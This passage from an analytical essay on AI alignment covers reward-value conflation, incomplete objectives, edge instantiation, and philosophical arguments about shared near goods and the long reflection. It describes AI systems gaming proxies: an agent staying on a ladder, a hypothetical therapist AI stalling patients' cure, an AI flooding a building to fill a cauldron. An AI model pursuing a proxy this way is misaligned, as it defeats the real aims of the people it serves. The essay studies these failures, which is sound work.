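The theorem applies to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If the proxy conflates reward and value to at least that degree, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1. Any slight conflation is therefore ruinous in some version of the three-state world, though it may do no harm in a given version. When M is large, conflation adds about β × M to the reward for each step in the instrumental state, while the end brings in about ε × M per step. Allowing for the cost of 1, the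 agent goes wrong when β is greater than roughly ε + 1/M, which is 0.06 in the example. At a β of 0.05 it keeps moving, as people want.

### How an AI could come to confuse the two

Designers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns faster when it gets feedback before reaching the goal. An AI can also learn to confuse means with ends from the people who train it. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. If she wants to be healthy but her assistant assumes she likes the taste, it will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

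A common way of learning what people want, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, has the same difficulty. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the method assumes that they choose the clip with more reward, but people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the value of a clip's last state to the reward in the clip. If the clips are one step long and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns V* up to a constant, so it conflates reward and value completely. In the three-state world with ε at 0.01, an M only slightly above 1 is then enough to give the agent the worst policy. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

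The researchers designed this world to produce these failures. They expect similar failures elsewhere if the agent cannot often visit some highly rewarding states but can often visit some high-value states whose own rewards are well below average. They have not proved a general theorem, and they concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

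The video game Montezuma's Revenge seems to meet both conditions. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, which ends the game, so the level can be completed only once. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on an estimated reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run plots the estimated reward, and Marklund and colleagues observe that it was high while the agent was climbing. This fits the theory well, though it is a single game and the match is informal.

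Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for gradually longer. An AI that learned from transcripts of these sessions might come to treat each minute of resistance as a success. Curing the patient, like completing the level, would end the chance to score again, so the AI could score higher by keeping patients at one minute forever. The company that sold it would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then settle on some other step of the treatment. Cancer screening is similar, because there are always more scans to read after a patient is cured.

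Rewarding a means can backfire, but it is not always a mistake. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to ride in circles around the goal. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best. In simple cases, it adds reward for a step forward and subtracts the same amount for a step back, so riding in circles earns nothing. To use it, designers have to know which rewards are for progress and which are for reaching the goal. They know this in chess, where Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) suggests 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, so that protecting the queen counts only if it helps to win. People who jot down a list of immediate goods have not separated means from ends in this way.

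### What a short list omits

Suppose they sorted the list and kept only the ends. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that an AI following such a list would still do terrible things because of what the list left out. He compares human psychology to a utility function with many parts, U1 to U245. (The number is illustrative, and he doesn't think people really have utility functions.) Programmers who give an AI ten commandments are at best giving it rough, faulty copies of the first ten parts, and the AI will give no weight to U11 to U245. His example is an AI that keeps people from harm but sacrifices their liberty.

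It isn't obvious why an AI that gives no weight to something should damage it. Most people give no weight to the gravel on Mars, and the gravel is fine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply the missing step, which is competition for resources. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the AI's objective mentions fewer than L of them. They make four main assumptions:

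- People always prefer more of any attribute if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The AI goes on until its proxy is as high as it can get, or keeps raising it for ever if there is no limit.

Therefore, if the world settles into a steady state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could lower that attribute further, spend the freed resources on something in the objective, and get a higher score.

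How bad this is depends on the floor. The main theorem also depends on the condition that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that people rate at u or better is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes the result either impossible or worse than u. In particular, if one good is lost without limit, the gains this makes possible in other goods cannot make up for the loss.

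Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if incomplete objectives are dangerous in the following sense. Optimising any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes will eventually bring utility to or below any given level, however low, if the floor for even one omitted attribute is low enough. Choosing the included attributes more cleverly or using a different method of optimisation doesn't prevent this.

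Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens if they reward any other pair. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If no attribute can fall below zero, an AI that puts everything into two of them gets about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. This loss is real but limited, and a catastrophe would require that something people care about could fall much further.

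Liberty and health can fall very far, as the theorem assumes, but its other assumptions fit immediate goods less well. Some goods barely compete, since a cure for cancer takes hardly anything away from friendship. The theorem also requires an AI that optimises without limit, and an AI that finds a cure and then stops doesn't do that. "Keep people safe" is more dangerous than "cure cancer" in this respect, because an AI can always make people a little safer.

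### Lists that people revise

The same paper also describes two ways a short list could work. If an AI could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, each gain on its proxy would be a real gain. This would be hard, because the AI would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. The alternative is for people to keep changing the list. They would name the attributes for which a given amount of resources would currently add the most utility, then watch what happened and update the list as their priorities changed.

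Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this makes things steadily better as long as the AI lowers unmentioned attributes only when doing so raises its proxy, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with people changing the list. The improvement lasts until the next attribute in line matters as much as those on the list. Such a list looks a lot like a list of immediate goods, since it names what is most pressing rather than everything that matters. The theorem therefore counts against a fixed list that an AI pursues forever, but it gives some support to a short list that people keep revising.

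People also manage with incomplete instructions. A decorator whose contract mentions only the colour of the walls will not paint over the family photographs. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), people naturally take into account the costs of actions that their community considers wrong, even when a contract doesn't mention them, and researchers will need to build AI that can do the same. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his ten commandments, which he thought only someone who was already human would understand. An AI that learns from human writing probably picks up much of this background, which makes the 2004 argument weaker than it was. But an AI could know that people would mind losing the photographs and still give that no weight.

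### Extreme ways to grant a wish

Even when a good is on the list, an AI may produce it in a form that nobody wanted. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* is named for cases where the highest-scoring way to meet a wish lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the alignment problem, suggested training AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. It would make each one as small as it could to get as many as possible, and they would be nothing like the smiles Hibbard had in mind.

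Ambiguity is only part of the problem. An ambiguous order may produce an odd result by chance, but an AI that seeks the highest score will tend to produce one every time. Yudkowsky credits Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. For example, an AI that makes people as safe as possible will drive their freedom to zero.

The obvious remedies are less useful than they appear. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is told to fill a cauldron and gets a higher score the more water the cauldron holds. It floods the building. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They then try a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, so that extra water doesn't raise the score. The AI builds more machines and keeps refilling the cauldron, because this raises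 the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Finally, they tell it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the building still meets that threshold, and another part of the AI's planning may favour it for an irrelevant reason, such as saving disk space.

The items on the 2015 list offer some protection against this because they constrain one another. An AI that cared only about reducing cancer might do best in a world without people. Keeping humanity from destruction rules that out, and letting people make their own decisions rules out many of the next-worst plans, such as confining everyone to a sterile room. But an AI that can consider far more plans than its designers may find an extreme plan that none of the three items blocks. It may also seem to work well for years, because a weak AI that wants smiles has no better way to get them than to make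 people happy, and happy people give its designers no sign of a problem.

Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis, and his cases are thought experiments. He sees three main ways to avoid the problem. Designers could build an AI that cares about everything people care about, one that doesn't optimise so hard, or one that avoids large effects on the world. The first would make a short list of goods pointless, but the other two, which he regarded as open problems, could work with one.

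### Judging by a list and optimising one

These faults don't show that immediate goods are the wrong account of value, because most accounts lead to the same technical problems. This is why Yudkowsky uses a placeholder for value. An AI that maximised a formula for humanity's extrapolated volition, for example, would be just as dangerous if the formula left something out. So if someone tells you they want a cure for cancer, you can honestly warn them about extreme solutions without first persuading them to want something deeper.

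There is at least one exception. If value were very simple, programmers could write it down in full, and the most extreme solution would be exactly what people wanted. Schmidhuber's compression view might be simple enough, but immediate goods are not, because there are many of them and people describe them loosely.

A defender of immediate goods can also argue that these faults count only against giving an AI the list as its objective, which the view never recommended. A person who uses the list only to judge the results is not searching for the highest score. She can see that the building is under water and ask whether the patients are healthier. If something she left off the list has disappeared, she can add it.

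This answers the worries about means and extreme solutions well, but it answers the worry about omission less well. If she keeps strictly to her list, she will approve of a world that has lost everything not on it. If she adds the missing item afterwards, it may be too late to get it back.

Developers also routinely turn judgments into objectives. Someone comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour is only judging them, and can sensibly prefer the clip in which the agent gets further up the ladder. But when a developer fits a reward to thousands of such choices and trains an AI to maximise it, the AI is rewarded for staying at the top of the ladder. Van Roy thinks an AI should therefore keep learning what people want while it acts, and check with them before doing anything drastic. For example, when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked, "are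 you really sure? even food?"

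## The argument that people agree more about near goods than about final ends

A list of immediate goods can be the only standard a group agrees on, even if it mixes up means and ends and leaves things out. Yudkowsky expected most people to outgrow such lists, but he described two conditions under which keeping one might make sense. The first is that people agree that something is good but not on why. For example, twenty sponsors of an AI project might all think freedom is good, each for a different reason, and still disagree however long they argued and reflected. It may then be sensible for them to judge the AI by how much freedom it has created, as measured by intuition. In May 2015 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended immediate goods in this way.

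The argument has three premises:

1. People agree much more widely that certain near goods are good than they do about the final ends that make them good.
2. Their disagreement about ends would survive any amount of debate and reflection.
3. People who share an AI should judge it by a standard that they share.

If all three premises are true, the sponsors should judge their AI by near goods. The second premise separates this argument from the case for extrapolation. If reflection would lead the sponsors to agree, they could judge the AI by whatever they would eventually agree on, and the list would only be a stopgap. Even if they stayed divided about ends, CEV might pick out freedom too, since it acts wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree. The third premise is a moral claim, and the other two don't support it. A sponsor who feels sure they know what is truly good may see no reason to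 settle for less because nineteen other people disagree.

### Primary goods and overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls needed something like the first premise for his theory of justice. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls held that they would still have a basis for choosing because they would want primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need for almost any plan of life. These goods include money and property, basic freedoms, opportunities, the authority that goes with a job or office, and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning the features of a society's institutions that let people feel that others respect them and that their aims are worth pursuing.

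People can want both primary goods and immediate goods without agreeing on what they are for. But Rawls picked primary goods because they are means, whereas an immediate good may also be an end. He was also concerned with what a society's institutions distribute, so his list covers letting people make their own decisions but doesn't mention a cure for cancer.

Rawls also gives the second premise some support. He thought that even fully reasonable people would keep disagreeing about religion, philosophy and morality, because human knowledge and judgment are limited and people's experiences differ. An AI that knew far more than anyone alive might remove some of these causes. His reasons therefore apply more to debates between people than to the unlimited reflection that Yudkowsky had in mind.

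Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, explained how a society divided in this way could still hold together. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines support the same conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. His model case has three views. The first is a religious faith whose teaching leads to toleration, and the second is a general moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third relies on no wider doctrine and holds that the conception's political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

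Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, which is like a treaty that two hostile states keep only while it suits them both. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants each believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have lasted only as long as neither side could win. Rawls's test is whether people would keep supporting the arrangement if their own side became dominant.

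The twenty sponsors might fail this test. One of them may support freedom only because the others would otherwise leave the project. Nobody could tell this sponsor from the rest while the twenty control the AI together, but a powerful AI could put one sponsor in charge of the other nineteen. The first premise therefore requires that people agree for reasons that would outlast such a change, and a vote can't establish that.

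### Agreement without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people who disagree about abstract principles can often agree on particular questions, whereas Rawls was mainly interested in the reverse. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a conclusion without agreeing on a full theory behind it. For example, many people want to protect endangered species. Some think we owe it to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. Sunstein quotes Mill, who wrote that people are "more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their first principles.

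Agreements can be incomplete in different places:

| What people agree on | What they still disagree about | Sunstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion |
| A mid-level principle | The theory behind it and the particular cases | Government may not discriminate by race, but people disagree about affirmative action |
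| A particular result, with a low-level reason for it | The general theory | A 60 mph speed limit makes sense and applies to the defendant Jones |

A cancer cure belongs in the last row, since people can agree that a patient should recover without sharing a theory of why health matters. Freedom, Yudkowsky's example, belongs in the first row. Sunstein observes that people believe in liberty but disagree about whether the law should make employers provide health care. The sponsors may likewise stop agreeing when they try to measure how much freedom the AI has created. One might count the people nobody interferes with, and another the people who can afford to do what they want.

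Sunstein also gives reasons for preferring incomplete agreements, and these reasons support the third premise. Such agreements let people who must live together avoid attacking one another's deepest beliefs. People who lose a case lose only that case, because nobody has declared their whole outlook unacceptable. A society that has not settled on a final theory can also change its views more easily. Sunstein is writing mainly about judges, partly because they lack a democratic mandate, and he thinks that grand theories have a proper place in democratic politics. AI developers are more like judges in this respect, because they also lack a democratic mandate.

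### Fair principles for AI

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel brought these ideas into AI alignment. He argued that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it in. Even a sponsor who had discovered the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. This is probably the best reason for the third premise.

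Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for a worldwide overlapping consensus, and he thinks human rights are the most promising candidate. People defend these rights for different reasons, and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The second is to ask what people would choose if, as in Rawls's thought experiment, they did not know who they were. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want to keep some human control and avoid large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The third is to combine people's views by voting or another procedure, although theorists have proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a few mild conditions all at once.

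Gabriel finds that people agree most about rights not to be harmed, which rule out some actions but give little guidance about what an AI should aim for. Rights to food, health care or education would give more guidance, but they have less support. This is a problem for the first premise, because an AI that cured cancer would be providing a good, not just avoiding harm. But people who reject a right to health care rarely think that health is bad. They more often disagree about who should pay for the care, and that disagreement matters less if an AI makes treatment cheap.

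*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes many AI systems rather than one that everyone must share. Each would follow norms that suit its role and that the people with a stake in it have agreed on. The twenty sponsors would then need a common standard only for the systems they use together.

### How far people agree

To test the first premise directly, researchers would ask the same people which goods they want and why, then compare how much they agree on each question. Recent surveys mostly cover only the first question, and their results depend heavily on how it is asked. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 48 percent chose curing diseases, more than any other hope, but each person picked three hopes from a list of 17, so random picks would have given each hope about 18 percent. When Anthropic interviewed Claude users about what they wanted,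 the most common main wish was to do better at work, at only 19 percent. Managing daily life and personal transformation came next, with 14 percent each.

The surveys had different respondents and different questions, but neither result shows much disagreement about what is good. Someone whose main wish is to do better at work presumably wants a cure for cancer too. The surveys measure what people put first, whereas the premise concerns what they would accept as good. Even if people agreed widely about what is good, the sponsors still wouldn't know how to rank two goods that conflict, much less whether one should always come first, which philosophers call lexical priority.

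Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 percent of answers, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. The answers averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and leaving out honesty does not mean that a person wanted an AI to lie. Two annotators working separately agreed only moderately about which values an answer contained (a kappa of 0.49). Some answers did conflict, though, over whether an AI should behave like a human being and over safety restrictions.

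### Agreement in words

The 49 percent who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. An AI that always deferred to experts would suit the second group and annoy the third. They also describe an international consultation, the Global AI Dialogues, in which people broadly agreed that AI should be accessible. In education, Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean adapting to each learner.

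Gabriel discusses a similar result from a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. People in an overlapping consensus can hold a principle for different reasons, and Gabriel welcomes this. But if they mean different things by the principle, they have no common principle to apply. Rawls similarly thought that agreement on principles of justice was worthless unless people also agreed on how to tell whether their institutions satisfied them.

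The sponsors could respond by being more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) says that lawyers do this when they cannot agree on an abstraction. The sponsors might ask whether people can still change jobs, leave the country and write letters that no machine reads, instead of asking how much freedom the AI has created. The cancer cure is already specific, and doctors with quite different philosophies can count surviving patients in the same way. But each narrow item covers less than "freedom" did, so the list must be longer, and the sponsors are more likely to leave out something important.

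### Shared mistakes

People can also agree on something, mean the same thing by it, and be wrong. Slavery was the example in the 1800 test, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, use present-day surveys to make the same point. They cite estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 undergo violent discipline in a given month. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan conclude that an AI should not simply adopt a population's preferences, and that people who hold such views may write them into any norms they negotiate.

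These figures don't quite show that majorities are wrong. Thirty percent is a minority, and the gap between 30 and 80 percent suggests that many adults hit children without believing they need to. Someone who won't say that bribery is "never" justifiable may still think it is usually wrong. But Kazeev and Phan also point to widespread factual mistakes. People in rich countries, for example, typically underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. A list of goods based on such beliefs could easily put the wrong items first.

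Kazeev and Phan instead propose a minimum standard for every AI. The AI should competently solve the user's real problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. They compare this minimum to Rawls's primary goods, because almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information and predictable rules. So they rely on the same fact as the first premise, that people with different ends need many of the same means, even though they deny that agreement makes a value right.

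A defender of near goods can reply that agreement was only meant to make the standard fair to those who share it. Kazeev and Phan themselves distinguish between the legitimacy of a process and the quality of the norms it produces. The reply is good enough for twenty sponsors whose AI affects nobody else. It is much weaker when the harm falls on people outside the agreement, as it does on children when adults agree about discipline. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives another example. Past moral progress often depended on wronged groups speaking up for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do.

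### Pleasure against satisfied preferences

Forethought also objects to the first premise itself. The essay accepts that people with very different outlooks now agree about goods such as health, wealth and autonomy, but argues that this agreement will probably break down as technology improves. People with different ends want these goods because they are useful for many purposes. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they will turn to the ends themselves, and advanced technology will let them pursue those ends much more exactly.

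Forethought's example uses two theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure, and preference theorists think it is getting what you want. Suppose a composer has painful arthritis and has to work at a tedious job. Both theories favour treating her arthritis and giving her enough money to leave the job. Now suppose an AI can do far more for her, including altering her mind directly. The two theorists still agree that she needed treatment for her arthritis, but they disagree about what else the AI should do. A hedonist would have it keep raising her mood until she lives in something like uniform bliss and hardly wants anything, including to compose. A preference theorist would think she had then lost most of what made her life good, and would instead have the AI help her finish the symphony she has always wanted to write, even if she finds the work miserable. The hedonist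 would think this a poor use of so much power.

The two sides agree about a smaller share of a society's spending as its resources grow. Suppose, for example, that each unit of resources spent on health is worth one point on both theories, up to 10 points. Each unit spent on pleasure is worth half a point to hedonists and nothing to preference theorists, and the reverse is true of each unit spent on satisfying preferences. If the society has 10 units, both sides want to spend them all on health. If it has 1,000, they agree about the first 10 and disagree about the other 990.

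| How the society spends 1,000 units | Hedonists' score | Preference theorists' score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on health, 990 on pleasure | 505 | 10 |
| 10 on health, 990 on preferences | 10 | 505 |
| 10 on health, 495 on each of the others | 257.5 | 257.5 |

Each side still values health as much as before. But if one side gets its way, the other receives only about 2 percent of what it could have had. Forethought thinks the real position could be worse, because by each theory's standards, the other's ideal life might rank below an ordinary one.

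The essay gives two further reasons not to read too much into present agreement. First, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to diverge. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Second, people have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure seems to have changed their beliefs as well as their behaviour, so this agreement might now pass Rawls's test. But people who conform only outwardly may stop when the pressure does.

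Forethought's reasons for expecting people to diverge also support the second premise. The essay argues that even with superintelligent advisers and no mistakes of fact or logic, people with different starting points could still disagree about which experiences are best or how to weigh one good against another. If so, the sponsors can't count on reflection to give them a common standard. Their shared list won't give them much of one either once they are healthy and rich.

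One solution, which Forethought itself recommends, is to trade. Suppose the preference theorists in the example would be fully satisfied with 30 points. They need 40 units on top of the 10 for health, which leaves 950 for pleasure and gives the hedonists 485 of a possible 505 points. In Forethought's version, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies. This works because one side wants only a small share of the resources. If both sides always want more, as in the table, an equal split gives each about half.

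The sponsors might also find that one near good lasts longer than the others. If the AI lets people make their own decisions, the composer can choose bliss or the symphony without anyone having to settle which theory is right. That would satisfy people who care mainly about how their own lives go, but not a total utilitarian, who also cares about what happens in the other galaxies.

### How powerful an AI the argument suits

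Rawls designed his theory for conditions of moderate scarcity, in which a society has enough to meet everyone's basic needs but not enough to give everyone all they want. The argument from agreement is also strongest in roughly these conditions. If an AI can cure diseases and end poverty but can't yet give everyone as much health and wealth as they could use, it has plenty to do that nearly everyone would call good. Its sponsors can judge it by those results without deciding whether the final end is pleasure or satisfied preferences. A much weaker AI that only helps people with their separate tasks hardly needs a common standard, because each user can judge it by their own.

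Shared judgments would cover much less of what an AI could do if it were able to redesign minds or settle other galaxies. Nearly all the sponsors would still call it a failure if it wiped everyone out, and they could still agree that it should cure cancer early on. But in the example with 1,000 units, these judgments would cover about the first 10. Calling the AI a success because everyone was healthy would ignore what it did with the other 990.

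## The argument that people should settle the long run themselves

One could also say that the AI should have left the other 990 units for people to spend. In 2015 Yudkowsky gave this as the other condition under which a list of immediate goods might be a sensible standard. Humanity may have a moral duty to work out the long run for itself, or at least to reach it through its own decisions, starting from immediate goods. If so, an AI that went beyond those goods and steered the world towards some final outcome would do wrong even if the outcome was good.

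Suppose two AIs both rid the world of disease. The first stops there, and over the next thousand years people argue, experiment and build a society that suits them. The second works out that people would eventually build this society and builds it for them in a week. The two societies are identical, but on this view only the first AI has done well. The second gets credit for curing disease but not for building the society.

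Unlike the argument from agreement, this one would apply even if everyone wanted the same future. But it more directly supports a limit on what an AI may do than a theory of value. Parents who think their children should choose their own careers still care whether the children choose well. Similarly, someone could forbid an AI to steer the long run and still care how the long run turns out. To reach an immediate-goods theory, they would also have to claim that the long-run outcome has no bearing on how well the AI did.

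In May 2015 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended immediate goods this way either. Several writers have since argued for securing a few near-term goods and leaving the rest to people, though not all for the same reason.

### Self-government, better answers and standing

A person might want humanity to settle its own future because self-government is valuable in itself, because people will find better answers by reasoning for themselves, or because nobody now alive has the standing to decide for everyone else. These reasons often go together, but they lead to different conclusions in unusual cases.

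Suppose we knew for certain that an AI would choose a better future than people would. Anyone who wanted people to decide only because they would find better answers would have no further objection. Someone who values self-government could still object, as an adult might resent a wise parent who ran her life well. Someone concerned about standing would object if a company had switched the AI on without asking, because that decision belonged to everyone, however well things turned out.

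If everyone alive had voted to hand the future to this AI, the complaint about standing would be much weaker, although people not yet born would have had no vote. The vote's effect on self-government is less clear. Unlike people who elect a representative, people who hand over every later decision have presumably stopped governing themselves.

So the worth of self-government and the AI's lack of standing can both explain how an AI could do wrong and still produce a good result. The hope for better answers is at most a reason to think that an AI that settles the long run is taking an unnecessary risk.

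### A breathing space

All three reasons appear in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. He hoped CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he expected direct voting to replace it once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He also thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In his view, they could switch a CEV off before the final launch, but steering it while it ran would amount to taking over the world.

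His case for people doing their own reasoning is more unusual. He thought people should "invent our own philosophies", and that an AI would harm them if it argued with them or even showed its reasoning. This is because CEV answers a moral question by predicting what people would conclude after thinking about it. If people came to rely on the AI, they would think about a question by asking it, and it would have nothing left to predict. This is a good reason for people to keep practising moral argument, but it doesn't show that they should never ask for help, since a student who looks up some of the answers at the back of the book can still learn the subject.

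CEV also leaves people less to do than the talk of growing up suggests, because the AI would act on conclusions they had not yet reached. One reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien gift. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and their donors were human, so this would be humanity solving its own problems, if only "on a highly abstract level". This reply is weak because the same reasoning would imply that humanity governs itself under a human dictator.

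### Security first, reflection afterwards

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea of a breathing space into a three-step plan in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to the extracts in *What is existential security*, he proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold a "long reflection" on what future would be best, and only then try to bring that future about. Existential security means that the risk of humanity destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. That risk includes extinction and any collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover.

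Ord's arithmetic shows why the risk has to stay low. If it held steady at 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe:

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 0.905

The total risk would also stay low if the annual risk were constant but tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total over a trillion years would be about 1 percent. The single goal of keeping humanity from destruction therefore commits people to lasting institutions as well as to surviving the present danger.

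In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explained why humanity should reach safety before it settles its long-run aims. He compared this to a house fire, where you put out the fire and fit alarms and sprinklers before you decide what to do with the house. He said later generations can work out what an optimal world would be, but only people alive now can get humanity through the present danger.

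The philosopher William MacAskill had already described the long reflection in interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill pictured 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is really of value. He thought it would be reckless to tell highly intelligent AIs to find out what is right and then do it, though he had some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He would have the AIs do moral philosophy and present arguments, while people made the judgments or handed them over very gradually. This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's plan, in which the AI acts for people but does not share its philosophy with them.

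In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) expects that a small group may have to use a powerful AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with another one. He agrees with critics that it would be wrong for this group to decide how the future goes. He thinks the group should end the acute danger and then pass the question to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth. He compares permanently fixing today's values to the Romans fixing theirs 2,000 years ago. He says a short reflection would be better than a long one, if it were enough.

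In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. A long reflection is only one form it could take. He compares a viatopia to a teenager's education, which is useful even before they know what they want to do with their life.

| Proposal | Near goods to secure first | What people settle later |
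|---|---|---|
| Ord's three phases | An end to immediate existential danger, and lasting safeguards against new dangers | What would best fulfil humanity's potential |
| Soares's fingerprints argument | A world in which nobody is about to destroy everyone with advanced AI | Which process should shape the future, and then the future itself |
| MacAskill's viatopia | Material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk | Which of many possible futures to aim for |

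MacAskill adds conditions for steering well, such as keeping options open and helping people reflect on their values. All three proposals include two of Yudkowsky's examples from 2015, preventing destruction and letting people decide, but none names a cure for cancer. The technological ability in MacAskill's proposal would presumably produce one, but humanity could reach the existential security in Ord's while people were still dying of cancer.

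MacAskill also criticises "protopianism", the policy of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which resembles working through a list of immediate goods. He argues that we can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to give people time to become wiser and safer. It might even lead people to pursue short-term gains at the expense of the long run.

So these proposals are not immediate-goods theories of value. Ord and MacAskill want near goods first because they expect this to lead to a better long-run future, and they would count a viatopia that didn't lead to a good future as a failure. Soares also wants the future to be great, but his worry about a small group deciding for everyone is partly about whether the group has the right to do so, which brings him closer to Yudkowsky's condition.

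### Hanson's world government

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objected to asking humanity to wait for centuries, let alone the million years that MacAskill once mentioned. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes passages in which he points out that societies change through many small choices that people make in similar ways. Within a few decades, these choices often add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted on whether to build cities around the car, for example, but rebuilding them now would be very expensive.

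Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does. It would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the reflection might go on for ever, closing off the options it was meant to keep open.

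In the comments on these passages, one reader suggests forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another replies that, with enough resources and coordination, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. A ban that narrow would let society drift while philosophers deliberate, but widening it would require the authority that Hanson fears. A third reader observes that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change. This suggests that people could tolerate a static world, though nobody had to keep those societies static by force.

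Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that a group expecting a large reward for being first to explore the galaxy would have a selfish reason to break the agreement and leave early. The more likely others think an early departure is, the less they gain by waiting. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. A powerful AI might do it instead, but policing everyone for 10,000 years goes far beyond supplying immediate goods.

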